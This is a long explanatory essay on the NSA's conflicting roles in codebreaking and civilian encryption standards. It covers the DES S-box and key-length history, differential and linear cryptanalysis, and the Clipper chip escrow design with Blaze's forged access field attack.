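# The NSA as codebreaker and security adviser: DES, Clipper, Dual_EC_DRBG and the lessons for AI developers

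## The NSA's two jobs and how they conflict

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US government's main organisation for making and breaking codes. It intercepts foreign communications and electronic signals and breaks the codes protecting them, which is known as signals intelligence. The other half of its dual mission is to secure the government's own most sensitive systems and advise others on securing theirs. Since the 1970s the NSA has influenced the encryption that ordinary companies and citizens use, and cryptographers have argued for about as long over whether its advice protected users or helped the agency eavesdrop. Developers of advanced AI now face a similar question, because they hold secrets that foreign governments want and can ask the NSA to help guard them.

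The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. On its website, the NSA describes itself as a combat support agency of that department and a member of the intelligence community. Up to 2013, a general or an admiral had always led the agency, according to the President's Review Group. This panel reported to President Obama in December 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a large set of the agency's documents. The NSA's director at the time also commanded Cyber Command, the military's unit for operations in computer networks.

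The NSA's formal duty to protect covers only national security systems, which are roughly the government computers and networks that carry classified information or serve military and intelligence work. It does not cover banks, hospitals or the Department of Agriculture. *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, an NSA recruitment page, gives the goal of the defensive work as preventing and eradicating threats to national security systems. Elsewhere the agency says it also focuses on the companies that supply the military.

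In *Under the Radar*, a history of the NSA's defensive work, Landau (2014) found that the agency rarely secures other systems, and attributed this to budgets rather than a legal ban. Some of the exceptions were important. In the 1970s the NSA warned IBM that Soviet agents were systematically listening to its executives' conversations on the company's private microwave network. When Google discovered intruders stealing its intellectual property, an attack it disclosed in January 2010, it asked the NSA for help. Critics found the request odd, given Google's own privacy troubles, but Landau thought it sensible because no other federal agency had the expertise. Still, a company in Google's position is asking a favour of an agency with other duties.

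### A flaw that everyone shares

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in the software of a popular network router. American hospitals and banks use the router, and so does the foreign ministry of a country on which the NSA spies. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer issues a patch that protects everyone who installs it, including the foreign ministry, and the NSA loses its access. If the agency keeps quiet, it can keep reading the ministry's messages, but the hospitals and banks stay open to anyone else who finds the flaw. The government has a formal process for making this choice case by case, but the process can't remove the trade-off, because the manufacturer can't issue a patch that works only for Americans.

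The President's Review Group worried that staff who have found a way into a device "may be reluctant to have a patch" that shuts them out. It thought their managers were also biased towards offence, because senior officials notice new intelligence from a break-in more than steady defensive work. The group described some of the agency's missions as "inherently conflicting" and recommended moving the defensive staff into a separate organisation.

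A serious argument for keeping the two jobs close is that breaking systems teaches people how to defend them, and vice versa. This overlap is a large part of why the NSA's advice is worth having. The group accepted part of the argument but said that experts on the two sides could go on working together from separate organisations.

For much of the Cold War, the NSA could often avoid choosing between exploiting a weakness and fixing it. The Soviet Union and its allies communicated largely on their own networks, so a weakness in a Soviet cipher machine put few Americans at risk. When the US military found a weakness in its own equipment, commanders could order their people to fix it without alerting the adversary.

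Commercial encryption upset this arrangement. Until the 1970s, the NSA mostly controlled cryptography in the United States, and the market for unclassified products was small, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Then banks and computer companies began to want their own encryption. The government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its civilian agencies in 1977, and manufacturers built it into equipment that private industry and sometimes foreign governments used. From then on, advice that made an American bank safer could also make a foreign target's messages harder for the NSA to read.

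This went much further with the internet and mobile phones. The Review Group observed that by 2013, people in combat zones were using the same phones, operating systems and encryption protocols as people at home. Civilian defenders have no chain of command through which to send a fix secretly, so they have to tell many system owners about it, which usually reveals it to the adversary too.

Shared technology also made it riskier for the NSA to keep flaws secret. The US military now buys commercial hardware and software and depends on privately owned infrastructure, so a flaw the NSA leaves open for spying may expose American forces. In June 2003 the agency approved the Advanced Encryption Standard, the public successor to DES, for classified information, provided the NSA had certified the product using it. The same published cipher can therefore protect American secrets, online shopping and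 a foreign army's messages.

### Keys, ciphers and standards

A cipher is a method, or algorithm, for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). Cryptographers prefer to publish the cipher and keep only the key secret, because outsiders can then look for mistakes in the method. If the method is sound, an attacker can do no better than a brute-force search, which means trying every possible key until one works.

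A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the NSA agreed to speed up export approval for certain products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and according to Landau, a personal computer of the time could break it in about a month. A 56-bit key is only 16 bits longer, but the same computer would have needed 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as long to break it, or more than 5,400 years.

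In an ordinary cipher the sender and the recipient use the same key, so they must share it in advance, which is awkward for a shop and a customer who have never met. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle offered a solution, public-key encryption. Each user has a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which decrypts it. Public-key methods are slow, so software generally uses them only to share a new ordinary key, which then encrypts the message. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a later family of public-key methods, gives the same protection with much shorter keys. Public-key mathematics also makes digital signatures possible, which let a recipient check who sent a message.

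Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. Physical processes inside a computer produce real randomness, but too slowly for all the keys modern communications need. A random number generator therefore stretches a short random input, the seed, into a much longer sequence that looks random. An attacker who can predict the sequence can work out the keys, however strong the cipher. This makes the generator a good place to hide a backdoor, a deliberate way around a system's protection that is known only to its makers and anyone told about it.

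Standards turn this mathematics into products by specifying an algorithm exactly, down to the form of its inputs and outputs, so that equipment from different makers works together. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) calls an algorithm without a standard "a mathematical curiosity". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the US Department of Commerce, publishes the federal encryption standards. It was called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) until 1988. Its federal standards apply only to government agencies outside national security, but companies in the United States and abroad often adopt them, so anyone who can shape a standard can affect equipment all over the world.

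### Who sets the civilian standards

The Brooks Act of 1965 put the Department of Commerce in charge of recommending standards for the computers that the federal government buys. In September 1984 President Reagan gave the military a large say over the security part of that work. His *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually cited as NSDD-145, made the director of the NSA "National Manager" for the security of the government's telecommunications and computers, answering to the Secretary of Defense and with authority to review and approve all security standards, techniques and equipment in the field. NBS could issue a computer security standard only if a steering group of cabinet members and senior officials approved it.

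NSDD-145 also covered "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. It instructed the government to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private companies in protecting information of similar importance. The NSA's new powers had limits. For example, it could not examine another department's facilities without the consent of that department's head.

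*The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, testimony given in June 1985 by Congress's auditor, GAO, called the directive a positive step towards a policy framework. It also examined how the directive might affect agencies that few people would count as part of national security. Others were more suspicious. NSA officials told Congress that their role was only advisory, but government contractors said otherwise. An internal memorandum that surfaced later supports the suspicion. Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA's director, wrote it, and the privacy group EPIC, a critic of the agency's expansion, obtained it under freedom of information law. As quoted in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, Brooks wrote that the NSA had "engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration and so removed NBS from the job.

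Congress took back the civilian part of the work in its *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which Reagan signed in January 1988. The Act made NBS responsible for security standards for sensitive information in federal computers, but excluded classified systems and certain defence systems. It told NBS to draw on the NSA's "technical advice and assistance" where appropriate, and to use the NSA's security guidelines to the extent that NBS itself found them suitable, which formally left the final decision with NBS.

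In practice, NIST had few experts to exercise this authority. Kostyuk and Landau report that its predecessor, NBS, employed no cryptographers when it first asked for proposals for a national cipher in 1973, and that its computer security division was short of money for decades afterwards. In 1989 the directors of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how the consultation would work, which set up a joint working group with three members from each agency. Either side could refer a dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce. Kostyuk and Landau thought Defense was extremely likely to win such disputes.

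The group's first task was a standard for digital signatures, which the NIST members asked for quickly at the opening meeting in May 1989. They favoured RSA, a public-key method that industry already used. But RSA can encrypt messages as well as sign them, and the NSA did not want a federal standard to help RSA encryption spread. The NSA members delayed, and in March 1990 they proposed an NSA algorithm instead. That July, after 18 meetings in 13 months, two NIST officials complained to their director that "these issues aren't technical, they're policy". Landau writes that the algorithm's keys, as first proposed, were too short to be secure. NIST approved the algorithm in 1994, after a change that allowed longer keys.

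Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that talks under the memorandum could delay, alter or block a NIST standard without the oversight that the law required. The National Research Council notes that officials at NIST and the NSA disagreed. The working group's minutes support the Office's conclusion, at least on the signature standard. The NSA had a right to be consulted, but it held up a decision that Congress had given to NIST.

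The broad division of labour has lasted. In July 1990 the White House issued a directive, NSD-42, which again provided for a national manager but dealt with national security systems. Congress repealed the 1987 Act's consultation clause in 2002, and later statutes kept civilian cryptography with NIST.

### Three ways to keep access

An agency that wants to keep reading messages that the public encrypts can limit the strength of the encryption, openly demand access, or hide a backdoor in it. DES illustrates the first method, Clipper the second, and Dual_EC_DRBG the third.

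Limiting strength usually means keeping keys short enough for a brute-force search. Anyone with enough computing power can then break the encryption, so the NSA has an advantage only while it has more computing power than everyone else. Users can see how long the key is and judge the risk. But computers get cheaper, so a key that only a rich government can find today may be within reach of criminals while the equipment is still in service. DES, which had a 56-bit key, is a complicated example because the NSA also helped protect it against a kind of attack that outside cryptographers did not yet know about.

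With declared access, the government announces that it will be able to read the messages, typically through key escrow, in which a third party openly stores copies of the keys and officials can obtain them. The cipher itself can still be strong against everyone. Users know the terms and can refuse to buy, but those who buy have to trust the people who hold the keys and the rules for releasing them. The Clinton administration proposed this for telephone calls in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which few people bought.

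A hidden trapdoor is a secret that the designer builds into an algorithm. Anyone who knows the secret can break the encryption, but to everyone else the system looks sound. This appeals to an agency with both jobs because Americans would seem to be safe from every eavesdropper except their own government. Intelligence officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for the belief that only the NSA can exploit a given weakness. That belief is true only as long as no outsider steals the secret or finds a way to replace it with another. Users cannot weigh a risk that nobody has told them about, and if they find out, they have reason to doubt the agency's other advice.

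Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006 and dropped in 2014, after press reports on Snowden's documents pointed to an NSA backdoor. When Landau wrote in 2014, the NSA had never publicly said whether it knew the secret relationship between the algorithm's two published parameters. She took the lack of any explanation for the parameters' origin as strong evidence that the NSA knew the relationship.

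## DES: protected against a secret attack, with a key short enough to search

### From Lucifer to a federal standard

DES began as a way to protect cash machines. Don Coppersmith, an IBM mathematician on the project, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that a banking customer asked IBM in the early 1970s to encrypt the messages between its machines and a central computer. He explained that a thief who tapped an unprotected line could record the message authorising a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already developed a family of ciphers called Lucifer, and a team under Walter Tuchman adapted it for banking.

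NBS, meanwhile, wanted a cipher for the government's unclassified data. Its first public request, in May 1973, produced nothing usable. After a second request in August 1974, IBM submitted its cipher. NBS had asked the NSA to evaluate the proposals, and Landau notes that no other government agency could do this. NBS published the proposed algorithm in March 1975 and issued it as a standard in January 1977.

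The NSA's staff disagreed about whether to help, according to a top-secret history of the agency by Thomas Johnson, an NSA historian. The National Security Archive, a private research group, obtained and published a censored copy, as its *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) explains. The censor removed one side's case. The other side held that securing one's own communications mattered more in the long run than exploiting the enemy's. Once the agency had decided to take part, Johnson wrote, the debate turned to "minimizing the damage". One hope was that a single influential standard would drive out competing ciphers and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about.

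### How DES scrambles a message

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, enough for eight typed characters, under a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and then repeats one operation 16 times. Each repetition is called a round. The basic tool is exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If mᵢ is the half-message that enters round *i* and kᵢ is the 48 bits of key that the round uses, the next half-message is

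mᵢ₊₁ = mᵢ₋₁ ⊕ f(kᵢ, mᵢ).

XORing the same value twice restores the original, so a recipient with the key can run the rounds backwards.

The function *f* scrambles the data, mainly with eight S-boxes (substitution boxes). An S-box is a fixed table that maps six bits to four. Before each lookup, DES XORs six message bits with six key bits. After the lookups, a fixed rearrangement spreads the output bits over different S-boxes in the next round, so that a small change in the message soon affects the whole block.

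Apart from its S-boxes, DES only moves bits around or XORs them. If the S-boxes did the same, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solve them for the key. The security of DES therefore depends on the entries in the eight S-box tables. NBS published the tables, but neither it nor IBM explained how the designers had chosen the entries.

### Following the difference between two messages

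Differential cryptanalysis is an attack on ciphers of this kind. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt messages of the attacker's choosing, called chosen plaintexts, and studies the results. An attacker who tries to follow a single message through DES gets stuck at once, because the input to every S-box includes unknown key bits. With two messages, the attacker can follow the difference between them. If *a* and *b* are the message bits arriving at an S-box and *k* is the key bits, then

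(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs without knowing either input.

Take the first S-box in DES, and consider inputs that differ by 110100, meaning in their first, second and fourth bits. The 64 possible inputs form 32 such pairs. If the table were perfectly even, each of the 16 possible output differences would come up twice. The published table gives these counts instead:

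| Output difference | Pairs producing it, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 0010 | 8 |
| 0111 | 6 |
| 0001 | 4 |
| 1101 | 4 |
| 0011 | 3 |
| 1000 | 3 |
| 1111 | 3 |
| 0100 | 1 |
| The other eight | 0 |

This unevenness gives away key bits. Suppose the attacker knows the message bits arriving at the box for two messages and also learns the difference between the outputs. Only some inputs could have produced that difference. XORing each possible input with the known message bits gives a list of possible keys. Here are the results for two pairs of messages:

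| Message bits | Output difference | Six-bit keys that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 000001 and 110101 | 1101 | 000111, 010001, **010111**, 011101, **100011**, 100101, 101001, 110011 |
| 100001 and 010101 | 0011 | 000000, 010100, **010111**, 100000, **100011**, 110100 |

The six key bits have 64 possible values. The first pair of messages leaves eight of them, the second pair on its own leaves six, and only 010111 and 100011 are on both lists. A third pair with a different input difference can usually rule out one of the two.

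With all 16 rounds in place, the attacker sees only the final output, not what happens at any individual S-box. The attacker has to choose a likely chain of differences from one round to the next and encrypt enough pairs of messages that some should follow it. Those pairs then help identify the right key bits. The attack needs more messages if the chain is less likely.

### What IBM knew and kept secret

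The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked out the attack in the late 1980s and published it in the early 1990s. Their best chain for DES disturbs three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. To continue the chain, all three boxes must give the same output for both messages. By Coppersmith's figures, the chance of this is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234.

Biham and Shamir found ways to bypass the outermost rounds, so the chain had to hold for only twelve rounds, six of which had disturbed boxes. Raising 234 to the sixth power gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, or 2⁴⁷, which is roughly the number of chosen plaintexts they said they needed.

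That is fewer than the 2⁵⁶ trials of a full brute-force search, so Biham and Shamir's attack was faster in theory. In practice, though, the target's machine has to encrypt the chosen plaintexts, whereas a brute-force attacker can try keys on their own computers. A machine that encrypted a million blocks a second would need about five years to encrypt them all. Coppersmith reasonably called the attack infeasible.

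He also revealed that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis, which they called the "T attack", by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. Changing one input bit had to change at least two output bits. No input difference could produce the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 pairs, a limit the example above just meets. The designers also chose and ordered the S-boxes to make the three-box chain as unlikely as they could. Biham and Shamir found that even small changes to DES could make it much easier to break.

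After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept these rules secret. According to Coppersmith, publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. When experts at an NBS workshop complained that they couldn't fully assess DES without the design criteria, IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss some of what the testing had shown.

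The NSA's knowledge of the differential method had helped to protect DES, an American standard. But because the method was kept secret, designers elsewhere went on building ciphers that it could break, which put the users of those ciphers at risk. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed one called FEAL, and from 1988 academics broke versions of it with early forms of the method.

In *Saluting the data encryption legacy*, Schneier concluded that the NSA had been two decades ahead of academic cryptographers in the 1970s. The gap for this attack was closer to 16 years, and IBM also knew about the attack. According to the journalist Steven Levy, IBM's researchers discovered it on their own, and the NSA then asked them to keep it secret.

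### A better attack that the design rules missed

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui found a stronger attack, linear cryptanalysis. It exploits simple relations between input and output bits that hold noticeably more often or less often than half the time. In the fifth S-box, for example, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, compared with 32 in an ideal table. An attacker can work out key bits by combining such biases over many rounds.

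Matsui's attack needed about a tenth as much text as Biham and Shamir's, and the attacker didn't have to choose the text. One of IBM's rules gave some protection by requiring each output bit, on its own, to look unrelated to any combination of input bits. But the attack can use several output bits together, as it does in the fifth S-box. Coppersmith could recall no IBM rule covering such combinations, and he recommended one for future ciphers.

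The designers protected DES well against differential cryptanalysis but only partly against linear cryptanalysis. They may not have known about the linear attack, or the NSA may have known about it and thought it impractical. Coppersmith considered it much harder to carry out than a brute-force search, so the short key remained the weakest part of DES.

### The argument over eight bits of key

Accounts differ on how far the key shrank because they start from different designs. The National Research Council starts from IBM's original version, with a 128-bit key, and Landau from a later 64-bit design. The negotiation with the NSA was about the 64-bit design. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), citing the declassified history, reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key to 48 bits and that they compromised on 56. Landau quoted a copy of that history that said only that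 "they compromised", and had to presume that "they" meant IBM and the NSA.

Diffie and Hellman, two of the inventors of public-key encryption, were the best-known critics of the shorter key. In 1977 they estimated that $20 million would buy a machine that could break a DES key in about a day, as O'Reilly's *Breaking DES* recounts. Their machine would test 10¹² keys a second. The table below applies that speed to each key length in the negotiation. The last column divides the $20 million by the number of keys the machine would find in five years of continuous running, excluding electricity and staff.

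| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Hardware cost per key found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5 minutes | $18 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours | $4,600 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 213 days | $1.2 million |

On average the search succeeds halfway through, so finding a 56-bit key would take about ten hours. In five years the machine would find more than a million 48-bit keys, about 4,400 56-bit keys, or 17 64-bit keys. With 64-bit keys, even a rich agency would have had to save the machine for its most valuable targets. Searching 64-bit keys as fast as 56-bit ones would have required 256 machines, costing about $5 billion.

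The government's experts disputed the price and the speed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), NBS officials told a workshop in August 1976 that a search with their existing machinery would take 17,000 years. That is about 134,000 keys a second, which is little guide to the speed of a machine built for the purpose. Most participants thought such a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990, $72 million would buy a machine that could try every key in a day.

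At another workshop, according to NIST's record, a participant estimated that a machine that found one key a day would cost $200 million. He said that nobody could deliver it before 1981 and that nobody would ever build it. Others claimed that the cost would fall tenfold every five years. At that rate, a 64-bit key would have given about 12 more years of protection than a 56-bit key.

NBS answered that DES would be safe for its expected life, and promised a review every five years. Critics replied that some data would stay sensitive for longer than that, and that a widely used cipher would be hard to replace. According to NIST's later retrospective, *Data Encryption Standard*, NBS knew of a remedy but didn't emphasise it in public. Users could apply DES three times with two or three different keys, a method that became known as Triple DES and raised the effective key length to 112 or 168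 bits.

Critics of DES also had reason to worry about publishing their work. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers that such articles might break arms-export law. The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own and that the government had not harassed researchers. But it also found that vague rules were creating uncertainty that hurt research. The National Science Foundation, which funds academic science, had also agreed to let the NSA help review cryptography proposals.

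### The 1998 search machine

In 1997 a large network of computers publicly broke DES by brute force, finding a key in about five months. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a dedicated search machine with two companies, according to *DES Key Search Project*. Officials had been insisting that such searches cost far more than outside researchers believed, and EFF wanted to settle the matter.

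NIST puts the cost at about $130,000 and the average search time at 4.5 days. Schneier puts the cost at $220,000, and NIST's figure may leave out some of the labour. Either way, a small non-profit could now do what people had argued in 1976 only a government could do.

The machine also provides a rough check on Diffie and Hellman's 1977 estimate. It tested about 93 billion keys a second, so matching the speed of their design would have taken 11 machines, at a total cost of $1.4 million to $2.4 million. That is about a tenth of their estimated price, without adjusting for inflation. If costs had fallen tenfold every five years, the price would have dropped more than ten-thousandfold. Diffie and Hellman were right that the key would become searchable, but they probably underestimated what a machine would have cost in 1977.

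They were also right that DES would be hard to replace. In his foreword to EFF's book about the machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would go on using DES for decades because of the money already spent on equipment. NIST's retrospective, written after the search machine appeared, still described the American financial industry as almost entirely dependent on DES. NIST was by then recommending Triple DES and running an open competition for a successor.

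### Conflicting accounts of the NSA's role

Critics in the 1970s accused the NSA of hiding a trapdoor in the S-boxes and of forcing IBM to shorten the key. Several people with inside knowledge responded. Tuchman denied that the NSA had designed any of DES. The Senate committee's staff interviewed people from the NSA, NBS and IBM and read more than 200 pages of documents. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, defended the agency in a public speech in 1979. Johnson's history was written for readers with security clearances. In 2011 Dickie George, the technical director of the NSA's defensive directorate, described the agency's role in a security conference talk, which Route Fifty covered in *NSA reveals its secret*. He had worked on one of the teams that evaluated DES in the 1970s.

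| Account | The S-boxes | The key length |
|---|---|---|
| Tuchman, IBM | IBM designed DES itself, and the NSA "did not dictate a single wire" | No separate explanation |
| Senate staff, 1978 | The NSA "indirectly assisted" and did not tamper with the design | The NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" |
| Inman, 1979 | The charge that the NSA weakened DES is "totally false" | The same denial |
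| Johnson, NSA history | The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen them | The NSA wanted 48 bits, and the two sides settled on 56 |
| George, 2011 | The NSA had to change them to resist practical attacks | The NSA saw no need to change "anything else" |

None of these people thought that the NSA had sabotaged the S-boxes, but their accounts differ on who improved them. Tuchman told a workshop that he had changed the tables to meet a security requirement that was new to him. Alan Konheim, another IBM designer, recalled sending the S-boxes to Washington and said that they "came back and were all different". Coppersmith presents the design as IBM's work, with technical advice from the NSA. Perhaps the NSA told IBM what the tables had to withstand and proposed changes, and IBM then checked and finished them. Who improved the tables matters little to users, because anyone can test the published versions,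 and researchers have done so for decades.

The disagreement about the key is more serious. Inman's denial is hard to reconcile with the Senate summary, which had said a year earlier that the NSA persuaded IBM to use a shorter key. Stanford Magazine fairly calls his statement "misleading, if not incorrect". He could have argued that shortening a key isn't tampering with an algorithm, but his listeners wanted to know whether the NSA had made DES easier to break.

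George may not have known about the negotiation. He said he had discovered evaluation teams he'd never heard of, and that their notes sometimes conflicted. Johnson's account deserves more weight on this point because he was writing for insiders, with no public to reassure, and what he reported was awkward for the agency.

The Senate staff also found that IBM had made all the decisions itself and had agreed that the key was long enough. That may be true, but the NSA was advising IBM on the cipher while also evaluating it for NBS, so IBM had good reason to accept the agency's advice.

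### Did the NSA make DES better?

There is a good case that the NSA helped protect DES. The S-boxes resisted an attack that outsiders wouldn't publish for another 16 years, and no practical shortcut through DES ever appeared. The NSA also recommended that the Federal Reserve use DES for fund transfers, which would have been reckless if it had expected foreign spies to break the cipher. An agency that cared only about eavesdropping could have left the S-boxes weak and said nothing.

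But an agency that cared only about security would not have asked for a 48-bit key. Both decisions make sense if the NSA wanted DES to be safe from everyone except an organisation with a budget like its own. Anyone clever enough to find a mathematical shortcut can use it, but a brute-force search mainly favours whoever can afford the most computers. Johnson wrote that the agency worked to strengthen DES "against all except brute-force attacks". Decades later Inman told Stanford Magazine the aim had been to protect people and companies "against anyone other than a country with a dedicated effort" to break the codes.

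This explanation fits the evidence better, although it doesn't show that the NSA ever built a search machine. According to Schneier, people widely believed by the mid-1990s that the agency could search the whole key space, but it has never been clear when the agency first gained that ability.

The 48-bit key that the NSA first requested would have failed even by Inman's standard, and DES users were better off because IBM didn't accept it. At Diffie and Hellman's prices, a machine that searched 48-bit keys in 20 hours would have cost about $78,000. The workshop sceptic's price of $200 million for a DES machine scales down to roughly $780,000 for 48 bits. A large company could have paid either sum to read a competitor's messages.

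Even at 56 bits, the protection against everyone else was temporary. The Soviet Union could also have mounted a dedicated effort to search the keys, and by 1998 a non-profit could do it. Inman has since changed his mind about how to balance intelligence collection against security. Citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet, he told Stanford Magazine that if he had the decision again, he would worry less about protecting the NSA's ability to collect intelligence and would ask instead how quickly strong encryption could reach the companies that needed it.

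## Clipper: strong encryption with government access built in

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that used DES to encrypt telephone calls. It plugged in between a telephone and its handset and protected calls to anyone else who had one. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that the NSA hurriedly drew up a replacement that wiretappers could decrypt, and that the government persuaded AT&T to use it by agreeing to buy many of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES models.

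The Clinton administration announced the replacement, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme that would give Americans better protection than many products on sale and let police keep tapping phones with legal authorisation. The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it, so manufacturers could buy the chip but couldn't see how the cipher worked. Two government bodies would each hold half of each chip's key.

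Skipjack's 80-bit key had nearly 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key. With DES, the NSA had pushed for a key short enough for a rich government to find by trying every value. It gave up that advantage with Clipper because the US government, unlike foreign governments, would have its own copy of the key.

The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced in February 1994 that the administration was going ahead with Clipper. NIST adopted the design as a federal standard, the Escrowed Encryption Standard, despite overwhelmingly negative public comments. Federal agencies could use the new standard or stay with DES.

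### How a Clipper call worked

When a caller pressed a button, the two devices used a public-key method to agree on a session key, a new 80-bit key for that call. Each device displayed four characters calculated from the key. The callers could compare these aloud to check that nobody was sitting between them and running a separate encrypted call with each.

Each chip also contained a permanent key of its own, the unit key, which its owner never saw. The chip encrypted the session key with the unit key and put the result into a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field:

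| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | 32 bits | Tells the government which unit key it needs |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | Gives the session key to anyone who has the unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false field |

Finally, the chip encrypted the whole field with a family key that all Clipper chips shared, and sent it to the other device. The receiving chip could remove this outer layer of encryption and test the checksum, which depended partly on the session key. It would not decrypt the call until it received a field with a valid checksum.

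The arrangements for the unit keys were elaborate. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, described them from the inside: Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the system for the government, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. A computer in a secure room generated each unit key, K, and split it into two halves such that

K = K₁ ⊕ K₂.

For example, if a four-bit key is 1011 and the computer randomly picks 0110 as K₁, K₂ is 1101. Someone who steals only K₁ learns nothing about the key, because all 16 possible keys are still equally likely. The two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury, each received one half of each chip's key. Officers from both had to watch the programming of the chips, and if one of them left the room, everybody had to leave. The officers then carried the halves on floppy disks in tamper-evident packages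 and locked them in safes that took two people to open.

### What an agent with a warrant did

Suppose an FBI agent with a court order taps a phone and hears only noise. The agent feeds the line into a special computer, which uses the family key to remove the outer layer of the access field and displays the chip identifier. The agent sends this identifier to both escrow agents, along with a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap and how long it lasts. A government lawyer must confirm that the wiretap is authorised.

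Officers from each escrow agent then bring its half of the unit key to the FBI. The computer combines the halves, uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call. One person's unit key is enough to hear both sides, because both devices use the same session key. Denning and Smid expected a later, automated version to deliver the keys within two hours.

Once the FBI had a chip's unit key, it could decrypt every call made with that chip. The rules required agents to delete the key when the authorisation expired, though at first they had to do this manually. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994), a report by a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, says that a defendant could not have had evidence excluded on the grounds that agents broke the escrow rules. The report also found that the policy for foreign communications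 was unknown. The Justice Department promised to decrypt them "within the law" but warned that it might not publish the procedures. The policy mattered because the government intended to let companies export Clipper devices, and the NSA could legally intercept foreigners' calls abroad.

### Blaze's false access field

Blaze got to test the system because NSA staff came to Bell Laboratories to answer questions about it. He and a colleague asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary on the internet, and the staff agreed. A week after they posted it, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him prototype cards for encrypting email and files, with permission to publish whatever he found. The chip in the cards used Skipjack and the same access field as Clipper, but unlike AT&T's phone, the cards would accept commands from an ordinary computer.

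Blaze wanted to know how the chip forced people to send a genuine access field. As he reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994), his card rejected a field from an earlier session, and it rejected a field with even one bit changed. But the receiving chip didn't know the sender's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the field really contained the session key. It could only test the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random string of 128 bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. This suggested a simple attack:

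1. Agree on a session key with the recipient in the normal way.
2. Generate a random 128-bit string and ask your own card whether it is a valid access field for that session.
3. Repeat until the card accepts one, which takes 65,536 tries on average.
4. Send that string with the encrypted message, in place of the genuine field.

Each try took about 38 milliseconds, so the average search took

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

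Sixty cards working together would need about 42 seconds. The recipient's unaltered card accepts the false field and decrypts the message. A wiretapper who removes the field's outer layer of encryption finds a random chip identifier and 80 meaningless bits, so the escrow agents have no useful key to hand over and the NSA's strong cipher still protects the message.

The attack did not weaken Skipjack or let anyone read another person's messages. Blaze noted that users who removed the government's access were, in a sense, safer than before. The attack also did not work on telephone calls. Few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection, and Denning and Smid pointed out that AT&T's phone gave users no way to test false fields and timed out if a valid one didn't arrive quickly.

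When the *New York Times* reported Blaze's finding on its front page in June 1994, the NSA and AT&T both played it down. An AT&T spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch, for *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), that the finding had nothing to do with the government standard, which covered voice, fax and slow data transmission. That was reasonable for phones, but the government was already extending escrow to computers, and the NSA had ordered at least 22,000 of the cards in April. The NSA's planning director said that anyone who wanted to avoid government access would choose something simpler. He had a point, since two people who both wanted to avoid it could use different encryption. Blaze's method was more useful to someone whose correspondents all had standard government-approved equipment, because only the sender had to use it.

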